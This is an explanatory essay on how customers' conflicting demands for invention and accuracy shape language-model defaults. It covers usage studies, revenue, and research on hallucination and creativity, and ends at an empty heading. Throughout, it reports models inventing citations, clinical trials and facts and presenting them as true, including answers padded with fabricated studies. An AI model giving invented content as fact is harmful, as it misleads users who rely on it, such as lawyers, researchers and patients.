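# Invention versus accuracy: how customers' conflicting demands shape what a deployed language model does by default

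## What do customers want when they ask for invention or for accuracy?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large language models, which are computer programs that continue text, and sell access to them. Some customers type questions into a chat window. Others are developers, businesses that build their own products on a model. A novelist or an advertising agency wants invention, which is content that deliberately goes beyond the model's sources, such as a story, a product idea or a hypothesis, while a law firm wants statements it can rely on. Often one model serves them all, and its default behaviour is what it does when neither the developer nor the user has said how inventive or cautious to be.

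A customer can want both invention and accuracy from a single request. Suppose a user asks for five new uses for a weak adhesive, with studies that support them. Finding new uses calls for divergent thinking, which means producing many different ideas. The request for studies has right and wrong answers, because a study either exists or it doesn't. An advertising agency looking for a campaign and a medical-device firm looking for a product could both make this same request.

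### How a model produces text

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller, 2026) gives the probability of a token with score z as exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens, where T is the "temperature", a setting the operator chooses. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly. Most systems then discard the unlikely tokens and draw at random from the rest.

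If the probabilities are good, always taking the most likely token, rather than drawing at random, gives the lowest chance of error at each step, but the results can be useless. When Fingscheidt and colleagues applied that rule to their own generator of driving videos, the picture froze after four frames. They conclude that some "hallucination" is a feature. Their text example supports this idea less well. They asked a small version of Meta's Llama 3 which river flows through Braunschweig (it is the Oker). On the loosest setting, the model wrote "Ocker". With a tighter cut-off, it named the Oste, a real river in the region but the wrong one. With the tightest, it named the Oder and then added that the Oder does not flow through Braunschweig. They see a trend towards truthfulness in these answers, but this is one question to one small model, and a plainer reading is that removing randomness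 did not supply the missing fact.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains why models get such facts wrong. A model first learns by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text that isn't labeled true or false. Large models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model that hasn't learned someone's birthday can only produce a plausible date. The researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of co-author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. Plausibility is most of what a reader wants from a story, but a citation can have plausible surnames, a real journal and a likely year and still refer to a paper that doesn't exist.

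Confabulation is fluent content that a model makes up to fill a gap, whether or not anyone wanted it. Hallucination is confabulation that is false and that the model presents as fact. Researchers use the two words inconsistently, which causes much of the dispute over whether hallucination is valuable. The alternative to filling the gap is abstention, which means saying "I don't know" or declining to answer.

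After the prediction stage comes post-training, in which the company uses examples, ratings and rewards to shape how the model behaves. The reward signal is a score used to make the model produce some outputs more often. Anthropic, for instance, trains its Claude models partly on a long document about their intended character. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. But this behaviour is not programmed directly. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that models learn their own strategies during training, and that the company's own researchers mostly cannot read them.

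Developers have a lighter tool in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In a post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Amanda Askell of Anthropic advises writers of system prompts to start by collecting messages on which the default behaviour isn't what they want. The agency's software supplier might write "be bold", and the medical-device firm's might write "cite only the attached files". Alternatively, the company that owns the model can use product segmentation, selling the two customers different modes, models or products.

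### Four outputs behind one phrase

People say a model "makes things up" when it does any of four different things, all of which could appear in one answer about the adhesive.

| Output | In the adhesive answer | Advertising agency | Medical-device firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared fiction | A short scene in which a florist hangs paper flowers for a wedding | Accepts it; it may become the advertisement | Has no use for it |
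| A guess marked as a guess | "It might hold a dressing on fragile skin, but I know of no trial" | Accepts it | Accepts it as a lead, never as evidence |
| A new idea that turns out sound | Reusable labels for laboratory trays, which work when someone tries them | Accepts it at once | Accepts it after its own tests |
| A false statement given as fact | A clinical trial, with authors, journal and year, that nobody ran | Rejects it on finding out | Rejects it |

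Declared fiction deceives nobody, because both sides know it is fiction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, notes that Anthropic uses the term "performative assertions" for what someone says while playing a character or a devil's advocate. A sound new idea is harder to recognize, because readers can't tell from the text that it is sound. When the model proposes the tray label, it looks much like an idea that would fail, and it takes a laboratory trial to tell them apart. Until then, the model can mark the idea as untested.

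The two customers differ in how much untested material they will accept and in who tests it. The invented trial is a problem for both. The agency might skim past it in a brainstorming session, but if it then appears in a client's advertisement, the agency has published a falsehood.

Invented references like that trial are not rare either. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the second half of the adhesive request. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked models dating from March 2023 to May 2026 to supply it without web search. Any existing paper counted as real, even if it was not the one removed. Still, 55.4% of the responses named a paper that did not appear in any of four bibliographic indexes. For the five models released in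 2026, the figure was 35.3%. When a model did name a real paper with a working identifier, it got the author list right only about half the time, and the usual error was a correct first author followed by invented coauthors. The medical-device firm could easily miss that error, because a quick search on the first author's name turns up a real paper.

Abstention helped, but a model can decline often without declining the prompts where it would fabricate references. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the prompts and had the lowest overall fabrication rate, 10.2%. Among the prompts it answered, though, 21.3% of the references were fabricated, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever declined.

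Web search also reduces fake references but doesn't eliminate them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links that ten search-equipped systems gave as sources. Between 3% and 13% were dead and had no record in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, so they probably never existed. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares older and newer models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families, all without internet access, and finds that the newer ones cite far more, so users see more fake references per answer even where the share of fakes has not risen. It conjectures that post-training with search tools taught the models to cite habitually, even when the tools are absent.

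### Two meanings of "accurate"

A customer who asks for accuracy may mean factuality or groundedness. A model's statements are factual if they are true, and grounded if they agree with the documents the model was given, which may be wrong.

Suppose the medical-device firm attaches its own laboratory report on the adhesive, and a typing error in the report puts the highest safe temperature at 80 °C instead of 30 °C. A model that repeats "80 °C" is grounded but not factual. The report never mentions skin, so if the model adds that some people's skin reacts to certain adhesives, that statement is factual but not grounded. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) explains a related pair of terms that researchers use: an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one goes beyond what the source can verify and may well be true.

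The agency would welcome the remark about skin. A firm that must trace every sentence in a filing back to a document may have to delete such a remark even if it is true. Part of the disagreement between creative and cautious customers is about whether true additions count as errors.

### "Hallucination is a feature"

The popular version of this claim goes back to a 2023 conversation between Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Marc Benioff, who runs the business software company Salesforce. In Salesforce's edited transcript, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Benioff asks for the most complex part of the hallucination problem, and Altman answers that a lot of the value of these systems is "heavily related to the fact that they do hallucinate". He says that people who just want to look something up already have databases, and adds, "You want them to be creative when you want and factual when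 you want". He says a company could do "the naive thing" and train a model never to say anything it is not 100% sure about, but the model would then lack "the magic that people like so much".

The slogan oversimplifies Altman's remark. He wanted both abilities and a way of switching between them, and later in the same conversation he described intelligence as including "a feedback loop to test" new ideas. But he did conflate new ideas with false statements. The rule he calls naive would forbid the invented clinical trial but allow the florist's wedding and the suggestion "this might hold a dressing", which doesn't require certainty that the dressing will stay on. Training that makes a model's statements safer might still make its ideas duller, and researchers have run experiments on this.

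Benioff took the opposite view at the same conference. ITPro's *Dreamforce 2023* quotes him telling the audience, "They call them hallucinations. I call them lies." Each man was describing his own market. OpenAI had a very popular chatbot, while Salesforce's customers are companies that deploy software for their own clients to use.

The best-known reply came from Oliver Bown, in *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, an essay that also ran as Nautilus' *When AI Hallucinates* (2023). Bown, who studies creative machines at the University of New South Wales, objects that people are rather good at creating without getting their facts wrong. He draws on the psychology of creativity, which describes creative work as a search that involves both generating candidates and evaluating them. Brainstorming rules postpone the evaluation so that judgement doesn't interrupt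 the flow of ideas, but people still evaluate the ideas later. "Our brains can freewheel generative ideation without mistaking our imagination for fact", he writes, though he grants that temporarily suspending disbelief may help.

In an example close to the adhesive request, Bown gave GPT-4 the first words of a 2004 paper title, "Development and the …", and asked for the rest. The model completed it with a phrase from a different paper on a related subject, which is quite good as free association but wrong as a reference. He also recalls a supermarket's recipe app that proposed an "aromatic water mix" whose ingredients would give off chlorine gas. This is roughly what happens when a system generates ideas without evaluating them.

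In 2023 Bown thought the user had to do the evaluating, because the models could not check anything against the outside world. Models can now do some of that checking. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works and let them correct their own answers. GPT-5.1's share of non-working links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6.1% to 0.1%. A working link does not prove that the page supports the claim, and a smaller model kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. Still, the improvement came from adding an evaluator, without restricting what the models could generate, which favours Bown's account of creativity but not his pessimism about the machines.

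### Does anyone pay for the falsehood?

Altman's "magic that people like so much" is a claim about demand. Sales figures can't show what the magic consists of, because subscribers buy the ideas and the false statements together. Customers' reactions to discovering false statements are better evidence, and those on record are hostile. In 2023, a New York court sanctioned a lawyer over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) treats the hallucinations found in the consultancy's report as an embarrassment, and *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes similar trouble for governments whose official documents contained invented references. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt), a personal newsletter and so a weaker source, mentions a refund by Deloitte and sanctions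 in more than 2,000 court cases.

On the other hand, people let a lot of false material through. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and found, by a conservative estimate, 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. They are concentrated in manuscripts that show signs of AI-assisted writing and among small and early-career teams, which looks more like a failure to check citations than a preference for invented ones.

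Some customers, such as propagandists and people who write fake reviews, do want falsehoods. But they ask for them knowingly, in order to deceive other people, and don't want to be misled themselves.

False statements can earn money even when no customer asks for them, because the customer may never find out they are false. An answer that lists five uses for an adhesive and cites five invented studies looks better than one that lists five uses and admits that no studies turned up. A customer who wants only real studies may well prefer the first answer and pay for it again next month.

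Some researchers argue that confabulation is useful in itself. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) examined three dialogue datasets whose responses had been labelled as hallucinated or true by annotators or the datasets' creators. They scored each response for "narrativity", or how much it reads like a story. Hallucinated responses scored higher in all three datasets, with 0.620 against 0.518 in one and 0.658 against 0.561 in another. But people, not models, had written the responses in the first of these. In the third dataset, where ChatGPT had written the hallucinated responses, the gap was smaller, at 0.655 against 0.638. Story-like text also tended to be more coherent, but narrativity explained almost none of the variation in coherence. The researchers did not test whether readers preferred the hallucinated responses, or whether they would still prefer them after learning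 that they were false.

*Valuable Hallucinations* (Chen and Wang, 2025) formally defines a valuable hallucination as a proposition that is not true of present reality but that someone could make real. A drawing of a building that does not exist yet would qualify, and so would the adhesive tray label. The paper's worked example is less convincing. Someone asked a model to explain "CCCC formulas" in chemistry, which do not exist, and it replied that the letters typically stand for "Concentration, Composition, Cross-Interaction, and Curvature" and described how chemists use them. Chen and Wang think this could inspire new research. Perhaps it could, but a chemist would get the same inspiration from "no such formulas exist, though one could build a framework like this", and would not spend time looking for literature that does not exist.

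Chen and Wang's experiment supports the same conclusion. They put 450 questions to the Qwen2.5 model twice, once plainly and once with instructions to reason, state its confidence and stick to the facts. Hallucinations fell from 124 to 101, and the share judged valuable rose from 6.45% to 7.92%, which Chen and Wang report as a gain in usefulness. But there were eight valuable hallucinations both times, so the share rose only because there were fewer worthless ones. Eight is a tiny number and rests on the researchers' own judgement, but it suggests that the careful prompt removed falsehoods without reducing the number of valuable ideas.

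The best argument for confabulation comes from science. *MOOSE-Chem* (2024), a project on generating chemistry hypotheses, reasons that novel hypotheses are by definition unobserved, so they all "come from the class of hallucination". *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) makes the softer claim that scientists sometimes find good hypotheses by linking seemingly unrelated ideas, and that in a model such a leap can resemble hallucination. If "hallucination" covers everything that goes beyond the sources, the argument is sound, and a customer who demands strict groundedness gives up discovery. But the argument doesn't justify presenting false statements as fact. A hypothesis that a researcher labels and tests is invention, and *MOOSE-Chem* itself aims for hypotheses that are more likely to be valid.

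*Can Hallucinations Help?* (Yuan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest experimental claim that false text can produce a measurable benefit. In the study, models described drug-like molecules in plain English, and their descriptions mostly disagreed with reference texts. Seven models then used these descriptions to predict properties such as toxicity. Their predictions were scored by the area under the ROC curve, on which 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Falcon3-Mamba-7B averaged 44.13% with the bare chemical formula string, 45.47% with true descriptions from the PubChem database, and 53.69% with GPT-4o's partly invented ones. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 41.71% to 57.51% with invented descriptions.

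These gains are real, but they start from below chance, and 53.69% is a poor score for a predictor. In the main comparison, the true PubChem text gave six of the seven models a higher average than any of the invented descriptions did. Llama-3.1-8B, the main example, reached 64.08% with the true text. None of the four conditions used meaningless filler of the same length, so some of the benefit may come from having more text. A drug company that adopted the method would still be paying for a more accurate prediction, and the false descriptions would stay inside the system, where no chemist would take them for facts.

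*Dreaming Is Not a Bug* (2026) proposes AI companions that "dream" between conversations, and it separates these inventions from what the companions tell users. The companions practise on invented scenarios kept in a closed, labelled store that users never see. The proposal still treats unlabelled hallucinations in a live conversation as bugs to suppress.

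## Who asks for which, and how much of the demand is each?

Companies and researchers have measured demand for language models in messages, tokens and dollars, and the balance between invention and accuracy looks different in each. The usage studies sort requests by topic or purpose, under labels such as "editing text" or "roleplay", so the reader has to infer how much made-up material the customer would have accepted. This is sometimes easy, since a player in a fantasy game expects invention, but the most common labels are harder to interpret.

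### Questions and editing in office work

Microsoft has published one of the more detailed counts. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a random sample of 175,274 prompts to M365 Copilot Chat, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. The prompts came from the week of 16 to 22 February 2026 and excluded educational institutions and data that has to stay in the EU. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned one prompt from each conversation to a category, without anyone reading the prompts. The model also received three other prompts from the same conversation as context for requests like "give me 10 more".

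Almost 60% of the prompts either asked questions ("information inquiry") or asked for work on text the user already had ("content refinement"). Generating new content, programming and analytical reasoning together accounted for about 20%. Summarising, ideation and planning, and meetings together made up about 7%, so brainstorming, where one would expect to find Altman's "magic", is a small share of what people type into this product. Small talk and entertainment made up little more than 2%.

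Almost a quarter of all prompts were requests to edit text. Someone who pastes in a letter and asks for a better one wants new wording and the same facts. This is a demand for groundedness, with the user's draft as the source document, so a model that adds a plausible but invented delivery date has failed. Content generation is more mixed. Some of it calls for invention, but it also includes reports and slides, which usually need to be accurate.

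An earlier and larger sample covered 5.3 million prompts from June to September 2025. Over that period, information inquiry fell from 38% to 33% of use, while content refinement, where the customer already has the content and wants it edited, rose from under 22% to 28.5%. Content generation stayed flat. Counts and colleagues think people are moving away from using chat as a search engine. But these are shares of a growing total, so the number of questions may well have risen too.

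The researchers also matched 105,000 conversations from February 2026 to the US Department of Labor's list of work activities. Editing written material made up 22% of what users were trying to do, while developing news, entertainment or artistic content rounded to 0%. "Thinking creatively" appeared less often than expected from the number of people whose jobs involve it.

### The same person asks for both

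In Microsoft's data, people in creative professions don't send a very different mix of prompts from people in cautious ones. Counts and colleagues grouped users by job title and reported each group's mix. The figures here are rounded percentages of each group's prompts, for five of the groups.

| Occupation | Asking for information | Reworking text | Generating content | Ideation and planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
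| Creative arts and entertainment | 33% | 26% | 16% | 1% |
| Marketing and advertising | 26% | 35% | 15% | 3% |
| Legal and compliance | 35% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| Healthcare and medical services | 31% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Science and research | 39% | 26% | 9% | 0% |

People in the creative arts asked for information twice as often as they asked for new content. Their share of questions was within two percentage points of the legal staff's. Moving about 14 of every 100 creative-arts prompts to a different category would match the legal staff's mix of requests across the study's categories.

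The demands for invention and accuracy therefore vary much more by task than by customer, which makes the contrast between the novelist and the law firm slightly misleading. A novelist who sets a scene in a 1930s hospital needs to know what the nurses wore, and a law firm needs ideas for arguments before it needs citations for them. A company that used the customer's profession to decide how freely its model invents would mishandle a large share of requests.

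Copilot sits alongside spreadsheets, so people in creative jobs may use it for paperwork and do their inventing elsewhere. Although the table is good evidence that creative workers have many factual needs, it is therefore weaker evidence that they rarely ask any model to invent.

### Consumer chat

For OpenAI's own study of ChatGPT, published in September 2025, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled conversations from the service, which had about 700 million weekly users, and sorted them into 24 topics. They estimated that work made up 27% of use. The equivalent estimate for Copilot is 82% to 89%, so people use the two products for rather different purposes.

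Counts and colleagues mapped their own categories onto OpenAI's to compare Copilot with ChatGPT. Writing was the largest category in both Copilot and the work-related part of ChatGPT. Across work activities, people used ChatGPT more for creative thinking and interpreting information, and Copilot more for making decisions, solving problems and getting information. About a third of the information requests to Copilot concerned the user's own company, about which ChatGPT would seldom have much information. The two teams used somewhat different classifiers and prompts, so small differences between the products mean little, but the overall direction is what one would expect given that people also use ChatGPT outside work.

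Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied a much smaller group. They recruited 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks. The users shared their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Participants were mostly young, two thirds were men, and many were students or gig workers, so the figures don't represent the four countries' populations. But the researchers could read the conversations in full, which makes it possible to check what the labels contain.

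GPT-5-mini sorted the conversations into OpenAI's topics, and the result was close to OpenAI's global breakdown. Practical guidance was the largest category, at 28.8% of conversations. Requests for information and help with writing each made up about 22%, and technical help made up 8.5%. These categories are broad. "Practical guidance" covers symptoms, religious practice and how to earn money online. "Writing" for work includes many CVs, job applications and professional emails. An applicant may want a livelier CV, but an invented degree could lose them the job. Health and wellness was the largest single subject in India and Brazil, at 8.0% and 9.2% of conversations, and consumers probably have as much to lose from a confident falsehood about health as about any other subject.

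The most striking change over the three years was the growth of "expressing", from a few percent of conversations to roughly a fifth in every country. The researchers use the term for sharing feelings, statements or reflections, which has little to do with creative writing, so the growth should not be counted as demand for invention. Newcomers did not cause the rise. Among 449 people with long histories, the share rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, and it rose for 81% of them individually. They may have learned that a model gives better answers when it knows more about them, or newer models may have prompted them to share more, but the researchers could not tell which.

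The estimate of one fifth is also too high. One of the researchers labelled 194 conversations by hand and found that only 35% of those the classifier had called expressive were correctly labelled. The classifier identified 78% of the conversations that were expressive. If those rates hold across the whole collection, a measured 20% corresponds to a true share of about 9%.

One of the researchers then read 100 of these conversations from each country. Nearly all of them contained a request as well as a disclosure. One user listed their symptoms and asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. Another had paid a large sum to an online seller who had stopped replying, and wanted to know what to do. These people want both a sympathetic tone and a correct answer. A topic label, or even an accurate mood label, doesn't show how much error a person will tolerate.

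### Roleplay and programming

Invention clearly dominates one part of the market, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers and hobbyists access to hundreds of models. Most of its analyses cover November 2024 to November 2025. Roleplay took about 52% of the tokens on open-weight models. Nearly 60% of roleplay on the platform was role-playing games, while writers' resources and adult content made up about 15% each.

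The researchers, who come from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, never saw the text of the prompts. OpenRouter ran a Google text classifier over the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts, from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The categories are consistent only from May 2025. The classifier sorts by subject, so a factual question about the rules of a role-playing game could be counted as roleplay.

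By late 2025, open-weight models carried about a third of OpenRouter's traffic, so roleplay on those models was at most about a sixth of all traffic. Closed models, which customers can use only through a company's service, handled about 42% of all roleplay tokens, down from about 70% in May. Programming grew from about 11% of all tokens in early 2025 to more than half.

Tokens are an odd unit for comparing these demands. By late 2025, the average request on OpenRouter contained more than 6,000 tokens of input and produced about 400 tokens of output, so a token count mostly measures how much text customers send in. Programming requests often exceed 20,000 tokens because they include existing code. A long story also uses many tokens, because chat software usually sends the earlier part of the conversation back to the model with each new message. Asking which river flows through Braunschweig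 takes about ten tokens. A person who asks fifty such questions in a day, and depends on every answer, uses far fewer tokens than someone who plays one long game.

OpenRouter's users can switch models easily, and they choose different ones for different tasks. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of the traffic to Anthropic's Claude models, while roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of the traffic to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This split may not mean that users are choosing between inventive and reliable models. Aubakirova and colleagues write that open models are popular for roleplay because they often have looser content filters and are easier to customize. A user who picks a model because it will write a violent or erotic scene wants looser limits on content, and doesn't benefit if the model also invents a clinical trial.

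Roleplayers also have their own standard of accuracy. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that success in this market depends less on factual accuracy than on consistency, coherence and keeping a dialogue engaging. For example, a character who loses an arm in one scene should not play the violin in a later one unless the story explains how. This is close to groundedness, with the story so far as the source document, so a model that is careless about its context would be bad at both writing fiction and summarising contracts.

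Programming, the largest category by tokens, fits neither side well. Programmers ask for new code, which is invention, but the code also has to run. If the model makes up a function name, the program usually fails within minutes. These customers can let a model try unusual approaches because they can quickly test which ones work. The medical-device firm with its list of adhesive uses either has no such test or has one that takes months.

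### Who pays

Unlike message and token counts, revenue reflects the difference between a free user's joke and a bank's compliance query, and in 2026 it shifted quickly towards businesses. At OpenAI, consumers brought in 60% of revenue at the start of the year. By August, businesses were bringing in more, finance chief Sarah Friar told shareholders, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. She had expected the two to draw level only at the end of the year. The company's revenue was running at $40 billion a year, about double the rate a year earlier.

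Anthropic depends on businesses even more. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, put their share of its revenue at 80% in June. The company's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026). *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. These totals aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, notes that Anthropic counts everything customers pay through cloud partners such as Amazon as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own portion of some such sales.

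Revenue is also heavily concentrated among large customers. In the twelve months to September 2026, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 brought in 74% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Sacra's account of the company's stock-market filing. About 40 million smaller customers brought in the other 26%. That averages roughly $2.2 million a year per large customer and $230 per small one. A survey that counted every customer equally would therefore be almost no guide to where the revenue comes from.

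There is some evidence that paying customers want accuracy. Office workers mostly ask questions and edit, and *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's explanation that businesses choose Claude because it follows written rules about safety and honesty. The filing also lists fabricated outputs among the risks to the business. But a company that is selling shares wants to describe its product attractively, and it has legal reasons to list every risk it can think of, so neither passage is strong evidence of what customers value.

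The published revenue figures are broken down by customer, not by task. Business customers include advertising agencies and game studios, which may want invention as well as accuracy. Rijo also reports that Claude Enterprise users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, which suggests that much of the money comes from programming, a task that requires both. Advertising further complicates the picture for OpenAI's consumer business. According to Forlini, 100,000 advertisers have signed up to place advertisements in ChatGPT, and they pay for a reader's attention whether the answer beside the advertisement is a poem or a train time.

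### What prices reveal about willingness to pay

If customers valued accuracy more than invention, they might pay more for it. OpenRouter's users see hundreds of models at very different prices, and Aubakirova and colleagues plotted each model's total use against the average price users actually paid per million tokens. A 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about one and a half times as much use as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, though it cost thirteen times as much ($1.96 versus $0.15 per million tokens). The researchers conclude that price matters little to demand overall, and that many customers will pay extra for reasoning and reliability.

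The first half of that conclusion is shaky. The chart compares different models, and more expensive models tend to be better. Their quality can attract as many customers as their price drives away, even if every customer cares a lot about price. A better test would follow one model through a price change. Forlini cites some evidence of that kind which suggests the opposite, a report in The Information that software engineers were increasingly using OpenAI's models after it cut prices several times.

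The second half may be true, but "quality" covers many things. Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have won customers by writing better code, following instructions more closely or making fewer things up. The researchers did not measure error rates, so nobody can tell from their chart how much accuracy is worth to customers.

The researchers also compared the cost of different tasks. The median across categories was $0.73 per million tokens. Finance, health and academic work cost more than that and had low volumes, and the researchers think users pay this premium because they need accurate and reliable answers. The results only partly support this explanation, because marketing is in the same expensive group, while legal work is in the cheap group with translation and trivia. If price followed the harm that a false statement could do, legal work would surely be near the top, since lawyers have got into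 trouble for citing invented cases.

Roleplay is also on the cheap side of the chart, with almost as much volume as programming. People who play games for hours may value each reply less than an analyst values a forecast. Or perhaps cheap models are good enough at fiction that nobody needs to pay more. Users may also have chosen open models for their loose filters, and those models happen to be cheap. Any of these explanations would put roleplay at the same point on the chart, but only the first concerns how much people value invention.

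Separating the two demands would require an experiment in which the same customers choose between two versions of a model that differ only in how often they are wrong, or only in how original their ideas are, with prices that vary from customer to customer. Microsoft's Bing once let people choose between a creative and a precise mode, but it charged for neither, so those choices don't measure how much users would have paid for either one.

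## Does a model have to give up invention to be accurate?

The demands of customers who want invention and customers who want accuracy conflict only if a model has to lose some of one ability to gain the other. If it does, a company that serves everyone with one model will always disappoint somebody; otherwise, better training could satisfy both groups. The claim that this trade-off exists has a formal version and a much more interesting experimental version.

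### The trade-off as an equation

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, write the trade-off as

A(θ) + α · C(θ) = κ

where θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts inside the model, A for its accuracy, C for its creativity, α for a positive weight, and κ for the model's total capacity. If κ cannot change, a small gain in creativity, dC, changes accuracy by dA = −α · dC. Whatever one side gains, the other loses.

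The algebra is correct, but Mohsin and colleagues assume the trade-off in the first line instead of deriving it. Their premise is that both abilities draw on a single stock of capacity, κ, and that a model always uses all of it. A training method that improved both abilities would seem to refute this, but a defender could reply that κ had grown. Without a separate way to measure κ, it is hard to see what result would count against the equation.

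Both parts of their informal argument, which resembles the one in *MOOSE-Chem*, are wrong. They argue that a model that kept to what its training text supports would never hallucinate but would also never produce anything new. Yet they report that 2% to 3% of the factual claims in common web collections are demonstrably false, so a model can repeat its training text and still be wrong. New sentences can also be true, such as "31,415 plus 27,182 is 58,597", which probably appears in no training set.

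Mohsin and colleagues also give a proof that every model must hallucinate somewhere. They number all possible models and questions, then define the right answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on, which makes every model wrong at least once. The proof counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. It applies equally to the least and most inventive models, so it shows that accuracy has a limit but not that invention reduces accuracy.

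Their discussion of uncertainty is more useful, and it undercuts the equation. A model can be unsure of the next word because it lacks a fact, as with the river in Braunschweig, or because many words would fit, as in the middle of a story. Mohsin and colleagues write that sampling freely from the candidate words leads to fabrication when a fact is missing but doesn't make a story less correct. On this account, the trouble comes from using one fixed temperature for both cases.

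In an experiment with that kind of fixed setting, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025, *Shakespearean Sparks*) put trivia questions to four older Llama models and defined creativity as the number of distinct correct answers. Creativity and errors both increased with temperature and with model size. The temperature result is close to inevitable, because a model that gives the same answer every time can score at most one, and a higher temperature produces more unlikely answers, some right and some wrong.

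A model processes text through a stack of layers and normally answers from the last one, but He and colleagues also read provisional answers from earlier layers. At each model size, one layer gave the best balance of creativity and error, and in larger models it tended to be an early one. If that is right, the answers customers normally see are not the best compromise available, and a model can have capacity that it doesn't use.

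### Changing the insides of two models

*Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) offers the most direct evidence that invention and accuracy are connected. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues altered the internal workings of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the effect on stories and trivia answers.

Such a model represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Every layer contains components that add something to this list. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each token separately. Glazer and colleagues treated each attention head as one component, and split each feed-forward block into four components because disabling a whole block did too much damage. They then replaced one component's output at a time with its average over a body of text, so the component still contributed its usual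 amount but its output no longer varied with the input text.

Glazer and colleagues scored the altered models on two kinds of story. In one, the model gets three cue words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and writes at most five sentences that avoid the obvious plot. These stories are scored on "surprise", the average distance in meaning between neighbouring sentences. In the other, the model revises a story to meet between 7 and 39 constraints, and GPT-4 judges the result. The researchers ranked the components by how much creativity fell without them, averaged the two rankings, and kept the top ten for each model.

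The researchers then tested those ten components on trivia questions. Disabling some of them, one at a time, improved the model's accuracy clearly more than disabling 200 randomly chosen components did. For example, the unaltered Llama named Greedo as the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars*. With one attention head in layer 11 averaged out, it correctly answered Jabba the Hutt. The alterations hardly affected how well the models predicted ordinary text, so general damage doesn't explain the fall in creativity.

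Their other method, steering, changes the activations directly. Glazer and colleagues took 50 sets of cue words and prompted each model twice per set, once for an unconventional story and once for a straightforward one. They averaged the activations over each story and subtracted:

v = mean(creative) − mean(standard)

The result, v, is a direction in activation space. They added αv to the model's activations at every token as it wrote. A positive α pushes the model towards the state it was in when it wrote unconventional stories, and a negative α pushes it away from that state.

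As α rose from −2 to +2, both models' stories became more surprising and their trivia answers less accurate. One model's accuracy fell from 54.2% to 44.0%, while its surprise score rose from 0.039 to 0.057. The other model's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 33.8%, while its surprise score rose from 0.058 to 0.083.

Glazer and colleagues then built a "hallucination direction" in the same way, from the activations behind wrong and right trivia answers, and compared it with the creativity direction. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, or angles of about 42 and 46 degrees.

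The effect was not limited to stories. The Alternative Uses Test asks for unconventional uses of an ordinary object, which is almost the same as the first half of the adhesive request. Steering towards creativity raised Llama's score on this test from 19.29 to 28.57, but Qwen's only from 10.08 to 10.51. On a test that asks for words as unrelated as possible, steering towards factual accuracy lowered Qwen's score from 68.10 to 60.68. The other three results from steering towards accuracy were small declines.

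### How much of this holds up

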